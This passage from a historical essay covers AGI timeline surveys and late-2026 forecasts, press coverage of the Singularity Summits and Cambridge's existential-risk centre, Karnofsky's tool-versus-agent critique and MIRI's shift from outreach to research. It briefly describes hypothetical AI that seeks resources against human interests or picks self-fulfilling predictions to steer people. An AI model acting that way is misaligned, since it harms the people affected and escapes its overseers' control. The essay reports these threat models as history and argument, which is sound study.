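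Armstrong still saw a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", although the data were sparse and the tendency was fairly weak among ordinary AI researchers. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose that range, a much larger difference than Müller and Bostrom had found in the dates the groups gave. Published predictions also have a selection problem, because people rarely write books predicting that nothing will happen for a long time. In a rough comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, surveys gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people.

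A forecaster can keep pushing back a predicted date without showing bad judgement. Suppose somebody believes that a crucial insight has a 4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has still not arrived after 17 years is 0.96¹⁷, or about one half, so this person's even-odds date is always 17 years away. They could consistently answer "17 years" in both 1960 and 2010, but they could not justify confidence in the date.

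Armstrong asked his audience to be more uncertain about when AGI would arrive. A listener asked whether he meant it would come later than people thought. He said the uncertainty should grow in both directions, since a crucial insight "might arrive tomorrow", and gave his own 80 per cent range as 5 to 100 years. He thought philosophers had been more useful on what an AGI would be like than anyone had been on when it would come. He drew a modest conclusion from Omohundro and Yudkowsky, that many designs might behave dangerously in unexpected ways and that programmers should be able to convince moderate sceptics that theirs would not.

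### The old dates in late 2026

Later surveys of AI researchers were much larger. AI Impacts lists one from 2023 with 1,714 replies. Its medians appear below with those from the earlier surveys.

| Survey | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
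| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

The years by which respondents gave even odds are close together, although the surveys used different definitions. The 2023 survey's definition was machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is much stricter than doing most professions as well as a typical person. Its response rate was only 15 per cent. A large number of replies reduces random error, but not bias from who chooses to reply.

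Open Philanthropy noted that until about 2016, the median forecast moved later by roughly a year for each year that passed. In the researcher surveys, the even-odds year then moved earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The forecasts of November 2026 are far earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down. By this they mean roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They are a handful of forecasters known for early dates, so like the 21 people in Washington, they are not a representative sample of the profession. But they had an outside estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one of the leading laboratories, a kind of evidence that nobody had in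 2009.

Most shorter-term forecasts that can already be checked underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. The public and the "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world politics, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, Armstrong's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, is also a Millennium Prize problem.

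Forecasts for one year ahead had been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for several tests of AI with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7 per cent. Forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94 per cent by that September.

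If the forecasts of late 2026 are even roughly right, the people at the AGI conferences expected human-level AI too late, and the most-cited authors expected it later still. The attendees' enthusiasm made them unrepresentative of AI researchers, but it did not make their dates less accurate. However, none of the years by which respondents gave human-level AI even odds has arrived, and its absence in 2022 does not show that a 10 per cent chance by that year was wrong. Müller and Bostrom's question was also about professions rather than mathematics, and Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment by late 2026.

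## Press coverage: TIME's 2011 cover and the Cambridge centre's launch in 2012

Most of the public, unlike most people who filled in surveys at AI conferences, had not heard the arguments first-hand. A weekend ticket to the 2009 Summit cost $498, and Forbes put attendance at a little over 800. Everybody else depended on journalists, who had to condense two days of talks into a single story and headline.

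### Time and the year 2045

Time's cover line for 21 February 2011 was "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". According to Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?*, every edition worldwide used it, and no popular publication had yet given the singularity such a mainstream endorsement. Lev Grossman's story drew on the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, whose atmosphere he called "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". He wrote that the singularity sounded like science fiction but was a serious hypothesis about the future.

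Kurzweil's name appears in about 30 of the 51 paragraphs of Grossman's story for Time (2011). The story opens with Kurzweil as a high school student in 1965, appearing on a television game show to play a piece of music composed by a computer he had built. About eight paragraphs are about life extension. Only one is mainly about the danger from AI, which otherwise comes up in a few scattered sentences.

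Of the 20 talks at the Summit, Kurzweil gave one, three were about life extension or medicine, and one was about AI risk. Grossman gave life extension almost the same share of his article, 16 per cent of the paragraphs against 15 per cent of the talks. He gave AI risk less than its already small share of the programme. The biggest difference was that Kurzweil was more prominent in the article than at the Summit. Grossman did not mention Hassabis or Legg, though few people at the Summit can have known about their plans for DeepMind.

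The cover line was wrong even about Kurzweil's forecast. In both the article and his book, 2045 is the date of the singularity, not the date when he expected people to start living indefinitely. Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report on the 2012 Summit, quotes him as saying that within 25 years, or by about 2037, medicine would add a year of life for every year that passed. Even that would not make people immortal. For example, people with a 5 per cent chance of dying every year always have about 20 years left on average, but half of them die within 14 years.

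Grossman's paragraph on danger also left out the main argument. He reported Kurzweil's view that nobody can know what a superintelligent machine would choose to do, and added that it might not want to compete with people for resources. He mentioned that the Singularity Institute wanted AI to be friendly, but not why this would be difficult. Omohundro had told the 2007 Summit that a machine with almost any goal would seek more resources. Among critics, Grossman focused on those who doubted that a computer could ever be truly intelligent. Readers could easily conclude that the main dispute was over whether the singularity would happen, but the institute was more concerned with whether people would survive it.

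Enthusiasts were pleased with the story. The Foresight Institute welcomed the "prominent and generally favorable" coverage, and Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* joked that any topic on Time's cover must be mainstream. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) called the story one more interview with Kurzweil and complained that it ignored pessimists such as Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president. The complaint was fair, but the article described the pessimists as fearing machines that would want to enslave people, as in the film *The Matrix*, whereas Vassar's colleagues feared machines that had no interest in people.

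### Immortality in other reports

Two months before Time's cover, Scientific American published a chapter in *Can You Live Forever?* that the science writer Carl Zimmer had adapted from an article for *Playboy*. The chapter covers the 2009 Summit in New York and begins with Chalmers on stage, asking whether a mind copied into a computer would be conscious and whether it would still be the same person. Zimmer left out Chalmers's remarks about machines building more intelligent machines, the part of his talk that led to his paper and the philosophers' debate.

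Unlike Grossman, Zimmer tested Kurzweil's claims at length. Kurzweil had shown the audience graphs of exponential progress, including in reading DNA. Zimmer noted that scientists had by then read the complete genes of 4,087 flu viruses, yet New Yorkers facing swine flu that autumn could only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. Understanding had not improved as fast as the tools. Zimmer also phoned Olaf Sporns, an Indiana University neuroscientist who studies the brain's network of connections. Sporns said of copying a person's mind into a computer, "This is not going to happen". But he expected simulations of whole brains to improve, and he thought robots with humanlike thinking were only a matter of time.

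Zimmer ended with a warning from Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had spoken at the Summit. Marcus had no patience with a speaker who promised humanlike AI in ten years, but he worried that people might one day build a machine that could make itself more intelligent without their help, and he wanted them to start planning for it. Readers who finished Zimmer's article learned more about AI risk than TIME's readers did, although its headline was about living forever.

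Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist, covered the 2012 Summit for Mic. His headline also mentioned immortality, although only two of that year's 14 talks had titles about life extension or medicine. He gave one paragraph to Muehlhauser, who said that saving the world required new mathematics for friendly AI. In the article's most vivid scene, a man in his sixties asks Kurzweil, "Do you think we'll make it?", and Azhar feels chills when he realises that the man means living forever.

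Kurzweil did some of the reframing himself. Steven Pinker, who had said in 2008 that there was no reason to expect a singularity, spoke about the decline of violence and did not mention the singularity. Kurzweil spoke next and presented Pinker's findings as further evidence for his own law of accelerating returns.

Stories about the Summits often focused on immortality, though John Markoff's 2009 front-page article was about machines outsmarting people. Hostile writers focused on immortality too. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, John Horgan ridiculed Kurzweil's promises by pointing to the failure of research on Alzheimer's disease. That failure is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's medical forecasts, but it has no bearing on whether a very capable machine would be safe.

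### A taxi in Copenhagen

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, discovered the subject through the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In Effective Altruism's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018), he recalls reading Yudkowsky's account there of Good's intelligence explosion. He checked the argument for errors as he would check a program for bugs, and found none. He decided he could contribute his reputation, a "brand" he could attach to arguments that people would otherwise ignore. He spoke at a Singularity Summit and then presented the argument to people who would never have attended one.

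In August 2011 Tallinn spoke about AI at a conference on the nature of time. FQxI (2011), an institute for research on the foundations of physics, held the conference partly on a ship from Bergen and partly in Copenhagen. A physicist in the audience described the talk the next day in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn had said he was sure that people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and feared that it would wipe them out. The physicist expected it to take much longer and thought that an intelligent species would know life was precious, so the way to survive an AI was to make it "really intelligent". A commenter replied that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would turn the Earth into paperclip factories. The physicist answered that a machine clever enough to do that would see the value of diversity. The physicist had heard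 Tallinn in person rather than through a journalist, and still disagreed with him about whether intelligence brings good values.

Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi with Tallinn on the way to the conference dinner. Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for *The New York Times*, Price (2013) wrote that he already knew of the idea of an intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all somebody so practical. Tallinn's success with Skype persuaded Price that a sensible person could hold this view, though it did not make Tallinn an expert on AGI.

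Price already knew Martin Rees, the astronomer who had written about threats to human survival. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), the two arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, where the three men met and agreed to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its website went up in June 2012. In August, Price and Tallinn published *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012), which quotes Vinge's answer to the question of whether computers would ever be as smart as people: "Yes, but only briefly".

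The University of Cambridge announced the proposed centre on 25 November. It would study dangers from biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI, but most of the announcement was about AI. Price and Tallinn argued that a thinking machine need be no more complex than the brain, which biology had already fitted inside a skull, and they thought it irresponsible to assume that computers would never reach that complexity. Once computers could write programs as well as people can, they argued, an intelligence explosion might leave people behind for good. Price compared the position people would then be in to that of gorillas, which are dying out because humans, though not hostile to them, control their surroundings.

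The argument's weakest step is from complex computers to thinking ones. A brain that fits in a skull shows that the hardware is possible, but someone still has to write the software, which Chalmers had considered the harder part. Price and Tallinn acknowledged the uncertainty and gave it as a reason for more research.

### The "robot uprising"

Within a day, newspapers and websites were reporting plans to study killer robots. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture from *The Terminator*, in which a military computer system called Skynet turns on humanity. *The Register*'s headline was "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES". Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* listed climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology beside AI, but only in the text below the headline. *Three technophobes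 join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, in Maclean's, described a group that included a co-founder of Skype.

A reader of the forum LessWrong tallied 16 of the news stories about the centre in the thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films, and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only one, from *New Scientist*, had no *Terminator* picture and did not mention Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The 16 were stories that forum members had linked to, out of at least 119 listed on Google News, so the proportions across all the coverage may differ.

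Other headlines were more sober. *New Scientist*'s *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) listed escaped robots with nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change. The Associated Press's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) compared the danger to the way people have threatened other animals by using up resources those animals need. This comparison is as easy to understand as a killer robot and much closer to what Price meant.

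The centre's warning became stronger as the press repeated it. Price had said in the announcement that, to the extent the risks were significant, leaving them outside serious investigation would be an additional danger. The BBC, which also quoted his interview with the news agency AFP, wrote that the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a "potential robot uprising". Harper's then wrote that the centre had "warned lest humanity become complacent about a robot uprising". The word "uprising" suggests malice, although Price had spoken of machines "that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". The BBC included that quotation only near the end of its article.

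Steven Hill based his column for a local Canadian newspaper, *Robot uprising to be studied*, on the BBC's report. He found three of the centre's four subjects perfectly reasonable and wondered whether the fourth, AI, was "mildly paranoid". The film did not help the other three subjects, and AI lost credibility by comparison with them.

The founders had supplied some of this material. The university's announcement begins with Good's ultraintelligent machine, mentions that he advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and includes Tallinn's comparison with cancer. The phrase "Pandora's box" came from Price. A project manager at the FHI said in the LessWrong thread that the centre had run a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash". He was unhappy with the coverage in *The Sunday Times* and said its more controversial statements were the journalist's own, but he was glad that the term "existential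 risk" was getting out.

### What Rees and Price said afterwards

Rees took the coverage in good humour. In an interview with Brooke Gladstone for WNYC Studios, he said he was amazed at the "generally positive response" and agreed that robots from films had given reporters "all the ingredients of a good story". Gladstone admitted that journalists were "cheap" about such things, and that coverage depended on the potential mayhem rather than its likelihood. Rees said this was why academics needed to work out which risks were serious, because the ones that appealed most to journalists might be the least probable. He seems to have had AI partly in mind, since he hoped a runaway computer was "no probability" and worried more about biotechnology.

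Price's January 2013 essay presented the argument to newspaper readers without the robot imagery. He compared human intelligence to a mountain on which our species has always lived. Its height, he argued, is a biological accident, limited by such things as the width of the birth canal, but it accounts for our control over other animals. Machines would not have these limits, so technology might produce greater intelligence.

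Price then replied to people who say that nobody can define intelligence. He argued that control over the environment is what matters, and that an automated furniture factory could seize resources people need without being able to do philosophy. He challenged people who think machines can never match us to say how far up the evolutionary ladder machines could get, perhaps to the level of fish or early mammals, and then to name the next thing biology did that no machine could do. This challenge makes it hard to claim that human-level AI is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect such AI soon. Price had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi.

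Price also defined existential risks roughly as catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault". Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one left out lost potential, so Price could present the subject to readers who had no interest in a transhumanist future.

He ended by comparing research on these risks to a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if an accident is unlikely. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog adds that the chance of harm must not be too small. Most people would pay astronomers to find out whether a particular asteroid might hit the Earth, but nobody should pay for research on the danger of summoning demons, however bad the result might be. The post argues that AI is more like the asteroid, since experts disagree about it.

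### Why reporters chose an inventor and a film

The same post gives four reasons for the robot pictures. An ancient university studying a wild threat makes a striking contrast. Editors illustrate stories with images everyone knows, and the Terminator is that image for automation gone wrong. Reporters also copy one another. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012), for example, cited the BBC and told readers that the centre would study the risk of robots taking over the world, "Terminator style". The public and other journalists then form their impressions from this coverage. According to the post, this feeds a "silliness heuristic", the habit of dismissing an idea because of what it resembles before considering whether it is true.

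Kurzweil could offer TIME more than any of the institute's researchers could. He had a life story, a predicted date for the Singularity and a promise that concerned every reader personally. He also gave about 60 public lectures a year, so he had an answer ready for almost every question.

Putting Kurzweil at the centre made danger look like a small remaining doubt about a process that would probably turn out well. The Terminator made the danger obvious but got the cause wrong, because Skynet fights people as an enemy, while Price and Tallinn feared a machine that was indifferent to them. Somebody who pictured Skynet would expect to be safe as long as nobody gave a computer weapons or a reason to hate us. Neither picture would lead a reader to ask how programmers could specify a machine's goals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became the Cambridge centre's executive director, argued in Templeton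 World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* that films need a protagonist and a story arc, so people who plan around them consider only the few futures that make good stories.

### What the attention brought

The case for the coverage is that people must hear of a risk before they can fund or study it, and a crude headline reaches more people than a careful paper. The LessWrong thread's author guessed that the number of people who knew the term "existential risk" had doubled several times in a day. In October 2013 the German government's scientific attaché approached the centre, and together they organised a meeting on existential risk in September 2014. Price told Hebden in 2015 that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER".

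The centre was slow to raise money and hire staff, however. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden it was a misconception that a university simply gives money to a centre with famous founders. He joined in the month of the launch, and it took him until 2015 to raise enough from grants and individual donors for three postdoctoral researchers. The headlines of 2012 therefore probably didn't bring in many donors.

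The connections of the centre's founders may have done more than newspaper coverage to make the subject respectable. They filled the advisory board with highly respected people, including Stephen Hawking, and Price said this was to counter any impression of "flakiness". Price had joined the cause because of a conversation, and Tallinn because of a blog. By 2015 the founders of DeepMind were also voicing concern about AI, which probably helped.

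Tallinn thought that lending his name to the arguments had worked, and in 2018 he gave Price's essay as an example. He told Effective Altruism that people could now talk about AI safety in public without being shunned, but that unemployment was still the strangest danger from AI that anyone could raise in respectable settings.

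## Why the Singularity Institute gave up its conference

Tallinn spoke at a Singularity Summit and gave money to the institute that ran it, and the organisers hoped to find more people like him. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) states that the Summit "spreads our core message, raises funds", and sometimes brings in leading researchers to work on problems related to AI. About 1,000 people attended each year. The institute wanted to attract corporate sponsors and hold Summits abroad, if these could make a profit. It sold the conference in December 2012 and changed its name in January 2013.

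### What the conference earned

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed some of the institute's staff. According to his notes, they told him the Summit was slightly "revenue-positive". The institute spent about $500,000 a year. It had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel.

The institute relied more on gifts than on ticket sales. In 2009 donors gave about $432,000 and the conference took in about $195,000. These add up to nearly all of the $631,794 the institute received that year, so the conference figure must be income before costs.

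The October 2011 Summit did much better, raising over $300,000 for the institute. About a third came from Tallinn, a third from other donors who gave during or just after the event, and a third from tickets. The total would cover most of a year's salaries, which were about $350,000. The ticket money is surprisingly low, since $100,000 would pay for only about 200 seats at the 2009 price of $498. Either most of the audience paid far less or the institute was counting what remained after costs.

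The total probably overstates what the conference achieved, because some of the donors might have given anyway. Timelines Wiki records that Thiel led a fundraising drive for the institute before the first Summit, and that Tallinn helped match other people's donations in the winter before the 2011 event. To correct for this, the institute would have needed to know how much the donors would have given in a year without a Summit, but it had held one every year since 2006.

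The institute said that three researchers, Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller, had gone on to produce important work related to its mission after speaking at the conference. The invitation to New York spurred Chalmers to write his paper, which makes him a good example. Omohundro is a weaker one because he was already working on self-improving AI when he spoke.

### Speakers who did not endorse the mission

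A writer for GiveWell (2010) had written that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. The writer did not think the institute was a good place to donate, but planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

In February 2011, Karnofsky told the institute that many impressive people had some loose connection with it, such as speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. He added that the people who seemed best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. The staff replied that Thiel and Tallinn both supported the institute. Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for somebody with a good rebuttal to its ideas, and had found nobody.

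Karnofsky also asked for achievements that an outsider could recognise, such as patents or commercial products. If the staff had unusual insight into AGI, he argued, they should be able to build better programs for harmless tasks like translation or speech recognition. The staff answered that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI might help somebody else build an unfriendly AGI first. Their position was consistent, but it gave a donor very little to judge them by. Karnofsky agreed to talk to Tallinn, and GiveWell (2011) published the conversation, in which Tallinn said he valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread the ideas.

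The conference did not settle Karnofsky's doubts about endorsements. He watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Summits and thought both disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected they might support the institute because of the Summit, or because they liked ambitious technology, and not because they shared its concern with Friendly AI.

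### The critique of May 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a post on the forum LessWrong arguing against funding the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was among those who commented on a draft.

Karnofsky's first objection was that a machine designed to be friendly would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument from the institute that the machine's goals were safe. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. But the programmers might have misstated their values, stated them correctly without seeing where they led, or given the machine a faulty picture of the world. He also thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

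He then proposed an alternative that he thought the institute had neglected. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each one and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, and contrasted it with an agent, which acts on its own conclusions. Both begin with the same calculation:

- A tool works out which action would best achieve a given aim, and then shows the user that action and its likely effects.
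- An agent works out which action would best achieve a given aim, and then carries it out.

He argued that programmers can usually separate a calculation from any action taken on its result, so they could build an AGI that only gave advice. It would have no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to study how to make an agent safe. He thought the institute was making matters worse by encouraging people to work on agents.

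Karnofsky also thought that the institute's picture of the future was too specific. Ordinary AI programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory of friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also thought friendliness might come with competence, because programmers tend to call software intelligent only when it does what they want. He put the chance at over 90 per cent that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

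The rest of the critique concerned the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, it set no clear targets, and its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational. It had also said little in public about a theft of $118,000 by two former employees in 2009. Some supporters argued that the cause was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this, as did the institute's leaders, who did not think their chance was tiny. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money aside until a better organisation appeared.

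### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser had become the institute's director in November 2011, after joining as an intern that April. He agreed with many of the complaints about its management. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. Muehlhauser said the institute had since improved its financial controls and won court judgments against the two former employees.

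Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did not concede the argument about tools. Yudkowsky argued that calling a program a tool does not make the mathematics inside it safe, and that people would need the same expertise to check a tool as to check an agent. A commenter in the thread gave the example of a machine built only to make accurate predictions, which might choose predictions that come true because people hear them. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to build them. One team could still build an agent even if all the others were careful enough to build only tools.

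Karnofsky's description of a tool supports Muehlhauser here. If a programmer can easily replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display, somebody else can easily change it back. Karnofsky had anticipated this, and answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would not bother with a theory of friendliness either. The remedy would then be security to stop people from launching such machines. The two sides therefore disagreed about who would build the first dangerous agent, which matters because research on friendliness does little unless the builders are worried enough to use it.

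Muehlhauser replied to the complaint about specific scenarios by broadening the institute's claim. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they might not do what people liked, and that research begun now could improve the odds, whether or not progress was sudden. Karnofsky thought this made the institute harder to support. Donors can check whether an organisation is solving a particular mathematical problem, but if its aim is to reduce the risk from AGI by whatever means seem best, they have to trust its judgement.

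Muehlhauser also explained why the institute had spent so little of its time on Friendly AI, though that was its purpose. A research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need very able mathematicians, so the institute first had to find people willing to fund or join it. He counted the Summit among its successes because it had brought in people such as Chalmers and Tomer Kagan, who became both a donor and a board member. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Summits but did not think these results were enough.

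### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published by Open Philanthropy, that his views on AI risk and two related subjects had changed "fairly dramatically". He had originally assumed that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry but did not bother to state them, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. He changed his mind as he got to know researchers in the field, saw how people received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

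Those reasons fit what he had said in 2011, when he gave his own opinion little weight and looked to people who should know more than he did. Open Philanthropy granted the institute $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. The 2020 grant provided more than seven times as much per year as the institute's total spending in 2011.

### The sale and the new name

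In its December 2012 newsletter, the institute told supporters that it had spent 12 years mainly building a movement. Muehlhauser wrote, "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He thought the community was now large enough to contain the researchers the institute needed, if it could afford to hire them.

The buyer was Singularity University, which ran courses on new technology for students and business leaders. Kurzweil was its co-founder and chancellor. In a press release of 6 December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it was acquiring the Summit, along with the institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. It planned to expand the conference to cover the subjects it taught, including energy, medicine and design. The institute would help produce some later Summits and receive money for research, though neither side announced the price. MIRI put most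 of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

"Mission accomplished" makes the decision sound more deliberate than it was. MIRI's *2013 in Review* dates the change to the middle of 2012, when Singularity University had offered to buy the Summit, and says the institute would have kept running it if the sale had fallen through. Karnofsky's critique had appeared shortly before, but it can only have been part of the reason, because the institute had already planned in 2011 to hand over its training in rational thinking to another organisation so that it could concentrate on research. It handed over the training in 2012.

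The name had to change because people would confuse the Singularity Institute with Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It had also asked researchers about possible names, and they said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013).

Supporters described problems with the old name. In the discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one wrote that when he mentioned the institute in the pub, anyone who knew the word said "ah, Kurzweil!" Another said that almost everybody from the press had confused it with the university. Others thought that "singularity" sounded like pseudoscience or had lost its meaning, as Yudkowsky had complained in 2007. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*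 describes taking the institute's ideas more seriously than Kurzweil's from 2006 onwards, but still being embarrassed to mention them. The word attracted Kurzweil's audience, which made it worth buying for a university that taught his ideas, but it put off some of the researchers whom the institute now wanted to hire.

### Mathematics instead of publicity

In April 2013 MIRI (2013) explained that it was doing less outreach because it doubted that more publicity would achieve much and because it could not match the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge, as coverage of the Cambridge centre had just shown. It chose mathematics because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that AI is dangerous. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. A small workshop cost only about $5,000. But the programme was still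 at an early stage that October, when Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

No Summit took place in 2013. MIRI's staff gave general talks to about 195 people at two universities, three companies and a meeting on effective altruism, a movement to find ways of doing the most good. Muehlhauser knew of donations only from the talk at the effective altruism meeting, which had an audience of about 50. When he met somebody who had begun to donate or do research, he usually asked how they had first come across MIRI or its close associates. The most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction teaching scientific reasoning, followed by his online essays on rationality. Muehlhauser concluded that talks about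 superintelligence attracted people interested in future technology, while the stories and essays attracted people who wanted to reason better and were more likely to help.

This evidence is weak, though it is some of the best about what the Summits achieved. Muehlhauser asked people informally in a year without a Summit, and he recorded only their first contact. Tallinn would count as a reader of Yudkowsky's blog, although he later spoke at one Summit and gave about $100,000 around the time of another. A conference may be better at turning interested people into donors than at finding them.

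By June 2014 MIRI was more confident that it had been right to give up the conference. Muehlhauser wrote in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and the new Future of Life Institute had reached the public, partly through their university connections and impressive advisers. Stuart Russell was talking to researchers at AI conferences. As a result, researchers were beginning to ask what technical work they could do, and MIRI hoped to tell them. In 2018 it withdrew further from public view by deciding not to publish most of its new research by default.

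### Back to the public

MIRI returned to public outreach in 2023, when Yudkowsky gave a TED talk and called in *TIME* for a complete halt to the development of more powerful AI. In 2024, as Duleba explained in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, it put policy and communication ahead of research on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Stewart, a new member of its communications team, wrote in a newsletter that MIRI made this change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

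MIRI had used the Summit to find donors and researchers, and a few hundred of the right people would have been enough. Its new campaign to persuade governments to stop an industry needs far wider support, so the campaign does not show that MIRI was wrong to give up the Summit. But MIRI made that decision in 2013 hoping that mathematicians could make enough progress before somebody built a superintelligence, and by 2024 it had largely lost that hope.

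MIRI also stopped relying on more prestigious organisations to speak for it. It wrote that many people at other groups agreed with it in private but gave "the watered-down version" in public, and that audiences had grown tired of careful political language. It would therefore say bluntly what it believed, even if this made it look strange. At the end of 2024 it had enough money for about two more years (MIRI, 2024). In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares took the same message to general readers in a book.

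## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

In June 2014, MIRI decided that it could leave public outreach to better-connected organisations. The newest of these, the Future of Life Institute, had opened in May. In January 2015, the institute brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico, along with many of the people who had spent years trying to get their attention. The organisers seem to have learned from earlier meetings. They put AI researchers in charge of the programme, invited the outsiders whom the 2009 panel had left out, and told the press nothing until the conference was over.

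### The year before

EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* names five founders: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, the statistics doctoral student Viktoriya Krakovna and Tallinn. They launched the institute on 24 May 2014 in an MIT lecture hall, where the actor Alan Alda chaired a panel. According to Tegmark's *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014), the speakers covered synthetic biology, personal genetics, automation and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn discussed the singularity. Like the Cambridge centre, the institute began with AI as one danger among several, but its first conference was entirely about AI.

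That spring Tegmark also wrote a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the Nobel physicist Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), published by *The Independent*, used a new Johnny Depp film to introduce Good's intelligence explosion. They wrote that the near-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compared advanced AI to a superior alien civilisation that had announced it would arrive in a few decades, and argued that people would prepare for such an arrival. Yet they saw little serious research on the subject outside four nonprofit institutes, one of which was Tegmark's own. Sceptics disputed an assumption behind the comparison, that people knew roughly when advanced AI would arrive.

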